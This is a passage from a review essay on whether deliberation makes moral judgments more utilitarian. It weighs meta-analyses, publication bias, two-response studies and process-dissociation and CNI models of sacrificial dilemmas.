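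The direction of the effect may instead depend on what people notice when they think for longer. In Switch and Footbridge, they may start to worry about their responsibility for killing someone who would otherwise have lived. In Tinghög and colleagues' lifeboat dilemma, they may realise that the injured passenger will die whatever they do, which makes the sacrifice easier to accept. That was the only one of the four dilemmas with a doomed victim, and the only one where people approved of the sacrifice more often after a delay. The baby would also die anyway in the usual version of the crying baby dilemma, one of Suter and Hertwig's three high-conflict cases.

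This explanation would also fit the finding Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe, in which only people with high working memory capacity judged a sacrifice differently when the victim would have died anyway. But it was devised after seeing the results, and a single lifeboat story is weak support. Researchers could test it by combining a deadline with scenarios like those of Moore, Clark and Kane, which vary whether the victim would die anyway. If the explanation is right, extra time should increase approval of the sacrifice when the victim would die anyway and reduce it when the victim would otherwise live.

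## What the combined experiments show

When small experiments disagree, researchers can pool them in a meta-analysis, which averages the estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. Two recent meta-analyses cover experiments on deliberation and moral dilemmas. In both, the average effect is in the direction Greene's model predicts, but it is so small that a typical experiment had little chance of detecting it.

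### Rehren's estimate

Rehren pooled 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits or delays, cognitive load, depletion, or "induction". Induction included instructions to think carefully and subtler prompts, such as giving people the Cognitive Reflection Test before the dilemmas. Rehren scored an effect as positive if people who could deliberate more gave more utilitarian responses.

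In a meta-analysis of this kind, an estimate with sampling variance *v* gets a weight of 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of the true effects. If the true effects vary widely, *τ*² is much larger than *v*, so a large experiment counts for only a little more than a small one. Some studies contributed several estimates, so Rehren's model also separated variation within studies from variation between them.

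The pooled effect was *g* = 0.06 (interval 0.00 to 0.12, *p* = 0.057), which narrowly misses significance because the lower limit is just below zero before rounding. Even a small average effect of 0.2 lies well outside the interval. Rehren could not calculate an effect for four further studies, but none had reported a significant result, so including them would probably not have strengthened the evidence for the dual-process model.

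The results varied a great deal around this average. Rehren attributed about 83% of the variation to real differences between effects rather than chance, and nearly all of that was between effects from the same study. These figures imply, by a rough calculation, that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an effect of 0.36 in one comparison and −0.24 in another would not be unusual. Comparisons within a study often share the same participants and treatment but use different dilemmas. Tinghög and colleagues' results for Footbridge and the lifeboat, for example, went in opposite directions. Differences between dilemmas are therefore a likely source of the variation, although variation within studies is hard to separate from variation between them because many studies contributed only one effect.

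Rehren also tested whether eight characteristics of the studies explained the differences. European samples had an average effect of 0.15 (interval 0.06 to 0.24), as did student samples (0.03 to 0.27). Rehren knew of no version of the model that predicts either result, and with this many subgroups, a few should reach significance by chance. Depletion had a larger average effect than load or induction, which is odd because it is the treatment psychologists trust least. The depletion studies included sleep deprivation, stressful tasks and a session of hard cycling, all of which could affect people's emotions as well as their capacity to think.

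### Signs of publication bias

Small experiments give imprecise estimates, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. In Rehren's collection they fell mostly on one side, with hardly any small published study finding an effect against Greene's model. A statistical test confirmed the asymmetry. The most likely explanation is that small studies with unwelcome results often went unpublished.

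Rehren corrected for this in two ways. The trim-and-fill method adds invented studies until the results are symmetrical, then recalculates the average. It added 17 studies, which lowered the estimate to −0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.05). The PET-PEESE method regresses the estimates on their standard errors, or on the squared standard errors, to predict the result of an experiment with no sampling error. It gave −0.11 (interval −0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that deliberation makes people slightly less utilitarian. Rehren warns that PET-PEESE tends to over-correct, and interprets the result as a sign of no average effect. That interpretation seems right.

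Both corrections assume that small studies would have found the same average effect as large ones if researchers had published everything. That may be wrong, because a laboratory experiment with 60 students may control their attention better than an online experiment with 600 people. Rehren found larger effects among students than among online workers. Some of the asymmetry could therefore come from better treatments in small studies.

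Comparing published and unpublished work is a more direct check for publication bias. The average effect was 0.08 in peer-reviewed studies (interval 0.01 to 0.14) and −0.05 in theses and other work outside the journals (−0.24 to 0.14). The unpublished average rests on only 12 effects and the difference was not significant, but it is in the direction that publication bias would produce.

### A larger collection with a significant result

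*Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 731 effects in 139 studies from 80 reports, including unpublished ones. It found a significant effect in the direction Greene's model predicts, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.10 to 1.26). One of the four psychologists who wrote it, posting online as rmrahal (2025), answered "It's complicated" to the question of whether intuition favours rule-following.

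Comparing this estimate with Rehren's requires a common scale. Suppose each person has some underlying degree of approval and says yes when it passes a threshold. If these degrees follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the logarithm of the odds ratio measures how far the treatment shifts them, in units where the standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. That is why researchers multiply the logarithm by 0.55, which is 1/1.81:

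*d* = ln(1.18) × √3/π = 0.166 × 0.551 ≈ 0.09

The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for a dilemma in which half of the people who deliberate less give the utilitarian response.

| Estimate | Standardized difference (95% interval) | Odds ratio | Utilitarian responses with more deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, all effects | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 1.18 | 54% |
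| Rehren, all effects | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | 1.11 | 53% |
| Rehren, personal dilemmas only | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 1.06 | 51% |
| Rehren, successful manipulation checks | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21) | 1.22 | 55% |
| Rehren, trim-and-fill | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) | 0.96 | 49% |
| Rehren, PET-PEESE | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) | 0.82 | 45% |

The change is smaller where people mostly agree. An odds ratio of 1.18 would raise approval of the push in Footbridge from 20% to only 23%.

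### Why only one of the averages is significant

The two main estimates differ by 0.03, which is less than the uncertainty in their difference. One is significant mostly because its standard error is smaller, about 0.02 compared with 0.03 for Rehren's. With the smaller standard error, Rehren's estimate of 0.06 would have had an interval from 0.02 to 0.10, which would have been a significant effect in favour of Greene's model.

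Some of the extra precision comes from a larger collection. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues had about twice as many studies as Rehren, whose rules were fairly strict. Rehren included only English-language studies of adults that used one of the four standard treatments and asked what someone should do or whether an act was acceptable. This excluded studies that asked participants what they would do, which matters because Klenk found that people answer the two kinds of question differently.

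They also took more effects from each study, about five on average versus fewer than two for Rehren. Effects from the same participants partly overlap, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Both teams used multilevel models to avoid this, but Fahrenwaldt and colleagues' model was also multivariate, meaning it analysed several related outcomes together. Differences in how the two models handled the overlap could account for some of the gap in precision. The outcome measures are a less likely explanation. Most of Rehren's studies used rating scales, and the conversion from yes-or-no answers is approximate, but a modest conversion error would hardly change an effect this small.

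The intervals overlap between 0.05 and 0.12. At face value, that is a rise of two to five percentage points from a starting rate of 50%. The true average may well be lower, because both collections draw on the same literature and searches for unpublished work find only some of it. In *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) cite the two meta-analyses and describe the link between intuition and rule-following as often small and inconsistent, which is a fair summary of both. Capraro (2019) also covers deontology, in a broader meta-analysis of cooperation, honesty and other social decisions.

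### What a typical experiment could detect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a proportion *p*₁ to a proportion *p*₂, an experiment needs about this many independent judgments in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a change from 50% to 54.1%, *n* is about 2,300 per group, or 4,600 people in total if each person judges one dilemma. Rehren's studies averaged about 195 people, and the largest had 2,686.

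An experiment with 195 people divided into two groups would detect the change only about one time in ten. More than a quarter of such experiments would find a difference in the wrong direction. A tiny effect and small samples are therefore enough to explain some of the contradictions between individual studies, without appealing to culture or procedure.

Asking each person about several dilemmas helps only modestly, because a person who approves of one sacrifice tends to approve of others. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, ten answers carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The chance of detecting the effect then rises only to about 16%.

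Low power also makes the significant results misleading. An experiment with 200 people needs an estimate of about 0.31 to reach significance, which is more than three times the larger of the two pooled averages.

### Were the treatments too weak?

Greene's model could be right about deliberation if most experiments barely changed how much people deliberated. If a treatment affects only one person in five, a rise of 20 percentage points among those people is a rise of four points in the whole group, which is about what Fahrenwaldt and colleagues found.

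Rehren's best evidence for this defence comes from studies that reported a successful manipulation check, a test of whether the treatment had worked. Their average effect was 0.11, significantly above zero. But it did not differ significantly from the average in other studies, and Rehren did not correct it for publication bias. The checks were also easy to pass. The most common kind compared response times, and a deadline can make people answer faster without changing how they reach their answers. Several studies of stress measured heart rate or the hormone cortisol, which can confirm that participants were stressed but not that they deliberated less.

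Stronger treatments should have larger effects, but Rehren found the reverse. Studies that combined treatments, such as a deadline and an instruction to think fast, had an average effect of −0.09 (interval −0.18 to 0.00, *p* = 0.043). This weakens the defence, but less than it seems to. More than three quarters of the participants were in studies by two pairs of researchers (Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman), so the result may depend on their particular dilemmas and procedures.

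Researchers have tried other treatments that Rehren left out. One is having people make moral judgments in a foreign language, which several studies suggest weakens emotion or creates psychological distance rather than increasing deliberation. Rehren also knew of two experiments that changed people's moods, but neither clearly supported the model.

Anyone who blames the results on weak treatments needs evidence that stronger ones work. Researchers could test this by mixing moral dilemmas with reasoning problems that have correct answers, under the same deadline or memory task. The weak-treatment defence would gain support if the treatments that most impaired reasoning also reduced utilitarian responses the most. It would fail for any dilemmas where a treatment greatly impaired reasoning but left moral verdicts unchanged. Rehren points out that if the treatments were ineffective, the experiments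 would be uninformative, so defenders could not cite the successful ones as evidence either.

### Were the dilemmas unsuitable?

In 2008 Greene and his colleagues recommended testing the model only with personal dilemmas that divide opinion. Rehren found an average effect of 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, slightly but not significantly smaller than in the other studies. Restricting these to dilemmas with substantial disagreement gave 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14), so the results do not support the prediction even for the kind of dilemma Greene recommended.

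A defender could propose a narrower category, since the personal dilemmas still differ in many ways. They would need to specify the category before seeing the data, then show a clear effect within it and a smaller one outside it. Defining the category by searching existing results for dilemmas that show the effect would be circular.

Rehren has more sympathy for the broader complaint that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of utilitarian thinking, and that researchers should use questionnaires that measure both impartial concern for others and willingness to harm. But most of the evidence for Greene's model comes from these dilemmas, so a defender who rejects them gives up the supporting results along with the unfavourable ones. Most of the studies were also small, few had preregistered their methods, and 43.5% reported no manipulation check, but these problems are reasons to distrust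 the positive findings too.

Quinlan and Cohen raise a deeper objection to the use of verdicts, arguing that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from a verdict only if three assumptions hold: people use only utilitarian and deontological reasoning, each kind consistently leads to one particular choice, and nobody misapplies either. If a dilemma splits people evenly, half may have reasoned each way, or everyone may have answered at random. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that experiments which depend on these assumptions can't test the theory.

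The pooled experiments can test the prediction that deliberation makes approval more common, because researchers can count verdicts without knowing how anyone reached them. Occasional mistakes don't explain why the effect is so small. If people give the opposite of their intended answer with probability *e*, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The error rate would have to be 40% to reduce a true difference of 20 points to four.

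### Do opposite effects cancel out?

The wide variation in Rehren's results makes this the most plausible of the defences. If deliberation makes people more utilitarian when the victims are doomed and less utilitarian when they are not, the average effect across both kinds of dilemma could be close to zero even though deliberation matters in each.

Deliberation could also have effects that cancel out within one dilemma. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng and colleagues asked people to think about the reasons for their judgments, which made them more sensitive to moral norms. If deliberation strengthens concern for both norms and outcomes, the proportion of utilitarian responses may not change. Rehren also pooled studies that measure concern for outcomes on its own, and again found a small, non-significant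 effect.

If deliberation has opposite effects that cancel out, it does affect moral judgment, but not always in the direction Greene originally claimed. His model did not predict that some people would become more attached to a norm the longer they think. A defender of this explanation would have to say in advance in which dilemmas deliberation will push judgments each way, and then find both effects in new data.

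A four-point rise in approval could also come from 12 people in 100 switching to approval and eight switching away from it, like the opposite shifts that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe. Experiments that give separate groups more or less time cannot detect this, because they measure only each group's total. Researchers have to ask the same people before and after they deliberate, and compare them with people who answer twice without the extra thought, since some will change their answers anyway.

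## Whether utilitarian answers can be intuitive

The corrective model implies that people who approve of a sacrifice first felt inclined to refuse it. Researchers have tested this by asking each person to answer twice, first with little chance to deliberate and then with more.

### The two-response method

In 2011, the psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues asked people to read reasoning problems and give the first answer that came to mind, then see each problem again and take as long as they liked over a final answer, as Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) describe in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*. People changed their answers between 10% and 30% of the time, depending on the task. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic*, made it harder to deliberate before the first answer with, for example, a tight deadline and cognitive load.

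Each answer to a sacrificial dilemma is either utilitarian (U) or deontological (D), so a person who answers twice can give four possible sequences. The invented figures below show two ways 60 out of 100 people could end up approving of a sacrifice.

| Sequence | First answer | Final answer | If most approval came from correction | If most people kept their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UU | Approve | Approve | 0 | 50 |
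| DU | Refuse | Approve | 60 | 10 |
| DD | Refuse | Refuse | 40 | 32 |
| UD | Approve | Refuse | 0 | 8 |

The corrective model predicts that most people who end up approving will show the DU sequence. UU should be rare, and there is no reason under this model to expect UD. The most useful figure is UU/(UU + DU), the share of final utilitarian responses that were also utilitarian the first time. It is 0% in the first invented case and 83% in the second.

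Some people will guess because they did not understand the dilemma in time. But even if everyone chose their first answer by tossing a coin, the share whose first answer was utilitarian would be only about 50%.

### How often people correct themselves

Bago and De Neys applied the method to moral dilemmas in the four studies of *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). Participants gave their first answer under time pressure and cognitive load, and their second with neither. In more than 70% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first had been too. Some participants switched to a utilitarian answer, but Bago and De Neys called such corrections "the exception rather than the rule" (quoted in the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*).

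The high share of utilitarian first answers counts against the corrective model, under which intuition should have produced deontological ones. The 70% figure does not measure how firmly people stick to their first answer. If 80% of first answers to a dilemma were utilitarian, about 80% of the people whose final answer was utilitarian would have started with that answer, even if their second answers had nothing to do with their first.

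According to the lecture notes, the results show that time pressure and load made people neither more nor less utilitarian. If the overall proportion of utilitarian answers stayed the same, about as many people must have switched from approving to refusing as from refusing to approving.

Bago and De Neys's results are also hard to reconcile with experiments that Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, in which cognitive load made people more reluctant to act at all. Approving of a sacrifice usually means acting, so the load in Bago and De Neys's studies should have made first answers less utilitarian. The conflict may be due to a problem with how the studies were designed.

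### Doubt among people who refuse

In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) tested whether people who refuse the sacrifice respond only to an intuition against killing or also to the number of lives at stake. They did this by reversing the numbers in familiar dilemmas. In the reversed version of Switch, pulling the lever kills five people and saves one, so concern for outcomes and a rule against killing both favour leaving the lever alone. Someone who considers only the rule should be equally confident about refusing in both versions.

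In three studies, participants judged two dilemmas in the usual form and two in the reversed form. They first read the background to each dilemma and then briefly saw a scattered or simple pattern of dots, which they had to remember while they read the choice and answered. They could not work out their answer before the memory load began because they did not yet know the choice.

In the first two studies, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each answer. In the third, they rated how difficult and conflicted the decision felt. When Białek and De Neys pooled the studies, inverting the third study's ratings to match the others, people who refused scored 0.63 points lower in the usual dilemmas than in the reversed ones. They had apparently noticed that refusing would let more people die than it saved. If noticing this required working memory, the drop should have been smaller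 among people remembering the harder pattern, but load made no significant difference to it.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain this. In the first study, people were willing to make the sacrifice 80% of the time in the usual versions and 12% in the reversed ones, so most had understood the numbers. People also didn't make up for the load by taking longer, since in the third study those with the harder pattern answered faster.

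It is less clear how much deliberation the load prevented. Białek and De Neys excluded about a quarter of their 650 participants for making too many mistakes on the memory task, and applied a stricter standard to the harder pattern. The people who remained under high load may have had enough working memory to remember the dots and still think about the dilemma. The pooled analysis of refusals included only 175 people. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, that is enough to rule out that load eliminated the drop in confidence, but not that load reduced it somewhat.

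Load did affect verdicts in the first study, which asked what participants would do. Those with the harder pattern were less willing to make the usual sacrifices, as Greene's original model predicts. This didn't happen in the other two studies, which asked what was morally acceptable. Białek and De Neys conclude that people can notice the conflict without deliberating, though they may sometimes need to deliberate to resolve it in favour of the sacrifice.

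A person can also notice a consideration without being inclined to act on it. Someone who refuses to pull the lever may feel uneasy about the five deaths but not be tempted to pull it. The two-response studies are better evidence that people are intuitively inclined to act on utilitarian considerations, because their participants chose the sacrifice under time pressure.

### The hybrid model

Białek and De Neys explain their results with a hybrid model. In this model, reading a dilemma prompts two intuitions at once, one favouring the sacrifice and one opposing it, and deliberation may follow. In the parallel model, the utilitarian response depends on deliberation from the start.

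In the version of the dual-process model that Bago and De Neys developed in 2019, the stronger of two competing intuitions determines a person's first answer, and the person feels more doubt when the two are close in strength. Suppose someone's intuitions about the sacrifice have strengths of 8 for and 4 against in Switch, and 5 for and 9 against in Footbridge. They will approve of flipping the switch and reject the push. If deliberation can shift the balance by at most two points, it will change neither answer. But in a lifeboat dilemma with strengths of 6 for and 5 against, they will approve at first and might then change their mind.

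The model therefore predicts that deliberation will seldom change a person's first answer, and that the changes will come mostly from people who were unsure to begin with. Deliberation may often supply reasons for an answer the person already has. The two-response results fit the prediction, but they don't confirm that deliberation supplies reasons, because someone who gives the same answer twice may have spent the extra time justifying it or may not have thought any further. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by asking people to explain each answer and checking whether the second explanation is better.

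Białek and De Neys made no firm claim about what deliberation does. They suggested that it might justify an intuition, suppress one, weigh competing intuitions against each other, or do several of these things. They also suggested that people might deliberate in support of a deontological response as well as a utilitarian one.

The idea extends beyond morality. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys challenges the "exclusivity assumption" that some responses can come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. He reviews evidence from several fields and finds "no solid ground for it". Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) likewise rejected the corrective model for choices between one's own interests and other people's, in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices*.

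The hybrid model's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If cognitive load makes people more utilitarian, proponents can conclude that the utilitarian intuition was stronger than the deontological one, and they can conclude the reverse if load makes people less utilitarian. Zheng and colleagues presented their experiments as a way to validate the model, although the results were mixed. To test the model properly, researchers would need to measure the strength of each intuition separately and then predict who will change their mind.

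### Is the first answer really intuitive?

The two-response method depends on people not deliberating before their first answer. But fast readers will have some time left before the deadline, and if they use it to override an intuitive refusal, researchers will record a correction as UU. The memory task is supposed to prevent this, and Białek and De Neys cite several earlier experiments in which it made people worse at logic and probability problems. But comparing one death with five is much easier than most of those problems, so people may still be able to do it during the memory task.

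This objection weakens the corrective model it is meant to defend. If people can complete the supposedly effortful part of moral judgment within a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, that part does not take much effort and counts as intuition by the usual definition.

A second worry is that people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make correction look rarer than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 people give the utilitarian answer at first, and 25 of the others would switch to it if they thought about the dilemma afresh. Then 50 of the 75 final utilitarian answers, or 67%, would have been utilitarian from the start. If 20 of those 25 people instead keep their first answer to seem consistent, the share rises to 50 of 55, or 91%. Researchers can check for this effect by having another group answer only once, with unlimited time. In this example, 75% of that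 group would give the utilitarian answer, compared with 55% of those who answered twice.

However, anchoring can't explain the first answers, since people give them before they have an earlier answer to be consistent with. It is therefore a bigger problem for the conclusion that deliberation rarely changes minds than for the conclusion that utilitarian answers can be intuitive.

Other researchers have used the method without a deadline or memory task. In two studies reported in *Metacognition in moral decisions*, Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021) asked people to answer moral dilemmas quickly and intuitively and to rate how right each answer felt. Participants then had extra time to reconsider. The ratings predicted how long they spent rethinking and whether they changed their answers. Extreme judgments, whether utilitarian or deontological, came faster and felt more right than moderate ones.

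The type of answer mattered much less consistently. According to *Conflicting Evidence*, deontological answers were associated with shorter response times in the first study but longer ones in the second, which was partly an attempt to replicate the first. The second result is the opposite of what the corrective model predicts.

Hu and colleagues followed a similar procedure with native English speakers who were fluent in Spanish. Their first study used 24 dilemmas from Greene's 2008 set, half of them high-conflict personal dilemmas such as Footbridge. After each first answer, participants said whether it was their immediate response, and the team discarded the trials where it wasn't. People who worked in Spanish took longer to decide, felt less sure and reversed their decisions more often, but the language had no effect on how utilitarian their decisions were. In this study and a second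 one, people who felt less sure of their first answer again spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

Instructing people to answer intuitively prevents deliberation less reliably than a deadline does, since people may not know whether they deliberated. But both teams' results suggest that people reconsider when they are unsure, and not particularly when their first answer is deontological. The hybrid model predicts this pattern, but a single process of accumulating evidence would also produce it, so these studies do not show which explanation is correct.

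### How a defender of Greene's model could reply

Białek and De Neys discuss the possible defense that Greene never held the corrective model. On this reading, understanding a moral dilemma requires seeing that each side has something in its favor, so merely reading the dilemma leads people to give some weight to both. Greene's model would then have been a hybrid model from the start, and the new findings would correct only a common misreading of it. Białek and De Neys take no position on what Greene had in mind, but they point out that nobody had tested the versions against each other.

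This reply preserves the model but makes it much less testable, since a deadline for answering could then favour either response. Greene accepted in 2023 that the theory "needs revision", but maintained that it "gets much right". *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* suggests that mixed results from behavioural experiments may do little to change the minds of many of the theory's defenders, who rely mainly on evidence from the brain.

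A better reply is that none of the four dilemmas Białek and De Neys used requires the agent to push or strike anyone. In three, the agent diverts a threat, as in Switch. In the fourth, the agent dynamites a tour guide who is stuck in the mouth of a cave, to save five people trapped behind him. Greene's model assumes only a weak emotional response in cases like Switch, so people could have utilitarian intuitions there and still need deliberation to approve of the push in Footbridge.

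Researchers could test this by using the two-response method on matched dilemmas with and without physical force, and imposing a deadline and a memory task for the first answer. If Greene's model is right about Footbridge, people who end up approving of the sacrifice should more often have refused at first when it requires force. If most of them approve from the start in both versions, that would be evidence against even the narrower claim that people need deliberation to overcome an aversion to pushing.

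## Separating concern for outcomes from concern for rules

Experiments on deliberation usually count how many people approve of a sacrifice. If fewer people approve under time pressure, the deadline may have made them care less about the lives they could save, more opposed to killing, or less willing to do anything at all. A yes-or-no answer cannot separate these explanations, because approving the sacrifice means choosing the better outcome, breaking the rule against harm, and favoring action over inaction. Psychologists have tried to separate them by adding dilemmas in which the same choice follows the rule and leads to the better outcome.

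### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used a method called process dissociation. They combined ordinary dilemmas, which researchers call incongruent, with congruent ones, in which acting would cause more harm than it prevents. In a congruent version of Footbridge, for example, pushing the man to his death might only spare five people from bruises. Someone who cares only about outcomes will push in the original and refuse in the congruent version, while someone who follows a rule against killing will refuse in both.

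Researchers who use the method assume that outcomes determine a person's answer with probability *U*. When outcomes do not, the person follows the rule against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- P(reject harm, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Rearranging them gives the two estimates:

- *U* = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)
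- *D* = P(reject harm, incongruent)/(1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her *D* is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. Ben rejects the harm in 95% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, so his *U* is 0.45 and his *D* is 0.91. Ben is therefore more sensitive than Anna to both outcomes and rules, but an experiment with only incongruent dilemmas would show no difference between them, because both reject the harm in half of those.

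Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered *U* but did not affect *D*, while a treatment meant to increase empathy raised *D* but did not affect *U*. Greene's original model predicts this pattern. However, Rehren lists only 56 participants for the load experiment. If they were split evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by about half a standard deviation for the result to be significant.

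Rehren also pooled 12 studies that measured *U*, with 2,577 participants. People who could deliberate more had slightly higher values of *U*, but the difference was not significant (*g* = 0.11, interval −0.01 to 0.23). This estimate is larger than Rehren's overall estimate for verdicts, as expected if verdicts mix opposing influences, but chance could easily explain the gap. An experiment would need two groups of about 1,300 people, roughly as many as in all 12 studies combined, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

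### Adding a preference for inaction

In process dissociation, the harmful option always involves acting. Someone who always answers no therefore rejects the harm in every dilemma of both kinds, which gives them a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 1. The method would classify them as a perfect deontologist even if they had not read the scenarios.

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the CNI model to separate concern for outcomes from concern for rules. The paper added dilemmas in which a rule favours acting, usually to stop someone else from causing harm. Researchers use the answers to estimate sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

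One of the scenarios concerns a police officer and the torture of a suspect. The table below shows its four versions and the probability of acting in each under the CNI model. The last column gives approval in one of the 2017 experiments, averaged over all six scenarios, using figures from *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020).

| Should the officer… | Rule favours | Outcomes favour | Probability of acting | Average approval |
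|---|---|---|---|---|
| torture a suspected kidnapper of children? | Not acting | Acting | *C* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 51% |
| torture a suspected art thief? | Not acting | Not acting | (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 29% |
| stop a partner torturing the art thief? | Acting | Acting | *C* + (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 68% |
| stop a partner torturing the kidnapper? | Acting | Not acting | (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 49% |

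The top row has the same structure as an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, and its formula comes from following a person through three steps. With probability *C*, outcomes determine the answer and the person acts. If not, which has probability 1 − *C*, the rule determines the answer with probability *N* and the person refuses. If neither does, which has probability (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*), the person refuses with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. There are therefore two ways to end up acting, and adding their probabilities gives:

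P(action) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Researchers choose the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that best fit all four rates. Here, values of about 0.20, 0.23 and 0.51 predict approval rates of 50%, 30%, 69% and 49%, very close to the actual rates.

The results for psychopathy show why the separation could matter. In a 2017 experiment with 198 people, those low in psychopathy had a *C* of 0.27, an *N* of 0.36 and an *I* of 0.59, while those high in psychopathy had 0.13, 0.00 and 0.53. By the formula, the high-psychopathy group should approve of 54% of ordinary sacrifices and the low-psychopathy group 46%, even though the high-psychopathy group was less sensitive to outcomes. Someone who only counted utilitarian responses would have wrongly concluded that the high-psychopathy group cared more about the greater good.

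Inattention could also explain this result. A person who answers at random has a *C* and *N* of 0 and an *I* of 0.5, which is not far from the figures for people high in psychopathy. Gawronski and colleagues reply that inattention cannot fully explain the result. They cite later research suggesting that people high in psychopathy misunderstand some of society's standards, and understand others but ignore them.

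### The effects of load and of thinking about reasons

Two of the 2017 experiments, with 194 people each, tested cognitive load. In both, load significantly raised *I* but not *C* or *N*. By the formula, approval of ordinary sacrifices should have fallen from 52% to 48% in one experiment and from 52% to 44% in the other. Researchers using a traditional analysis might have concluded that load interferes with weighing outcomes, even though most of the change came from a greater reluctance to act.

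These experiments are weaker evidence that load does not affect concern for outcomes. *C* fell slightly in both, and roughly combining the two results gives *p* = 0.07. However, Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that the standard software for the CNI model seems to treat each person's many answers as independent, which makes *p*-values too small. They also found that a single dilemma seemed to produce most of the load effect. When Gawronski and colleagues later dropped one scenario that had not worked properly, load still raised *I* in both experiments, but this answers the criticism only if the dropped scenario was the one that had produced most of the effect.

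Other treatments have given inconsistent results. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) describes a study in which time pressure lowered *C* but did not affect *N* or *I*. The same researchers then told people to deliberate and found no significant effect on *C*.

Ng and colleagues changed what people thought about rather than how much they could think. Participants judged 48 dilemmas. Some had to follow their gut reactions, while others had to think of reasons to justify their answers. In the last experiment, a third group had to think about their gut reactions before answering, to test whether any kind of thinking would have the same effect as thinking of reasons. The table gives the estimates from these experiments and the two experiments on cognitive load.

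| Experiment | Condition | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, first load experiment | Low load | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| | High load | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 2017, second load experiment | Low load | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| | High load | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Ng and colleagues, 165 online workers | Gut reaction | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | Reasons | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Ng and colleagues, 249 students | Gut reaction | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
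| | Reasons | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Ng and colleagues, 503 people in the UK | Gut reaction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| | Thinking about gut reaction | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | Reasons | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons raised *N* significantly in all three experiments. It raised *C* only among the students, where the effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.043). Greene's original model would suggest the opposite pattern, since people looking for reasons should be more likely to weigh costs and benefits. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view that people invent reasons only after intuition has settled the matter.

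In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, students in both conditions approved of an average of 5.2 out of 12 sacrifices. The averages matched because one group's greater concern for rules (*N*) made it less willing to approve, while its greater concern for outcomes (*C*) made it more willing.

It is less clear that reasoning itself produced the higher *N*. Participants in the reasons groups knew they would have to explain themselves at the end, and the others knew they would not. People who expect to justify their answers may choose ones that are easy to defend, and "I refused to kill an innocent person" is easier to defend than the alternative. The experiments also don't show what happens when people deliberate more, because the groups spent about the same time on the dilemmas once Ng and colleagues removed a few very slow participants from the first experiment.

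### Whether people read the scenarios as intended

All these estimates depend on participants agreeing with the researchers about what the rule requires and which outcome is better. Baron and Goodwin doubt that they do. In one scenario from 2017, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless they receive a ransom, which they will use to buy weapons. The researchers counted paying as following a norm and refusing as concern for the people the weapons would kill. But someone could refuse because of a rule against giving in to kidnappers, or pay because they expect a public beheading to do more damage overall.

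Baron and Goodwin also argue that stopping someone else's harmful act is not simply the reverse of committing one. The duty not to kill is usually stronger than the duty to prevent a killing. A surgeon who blocks a colleague may also provoke retaliation or undermine the hospital's chain of command, and the colleague may know something the surgeon does not.

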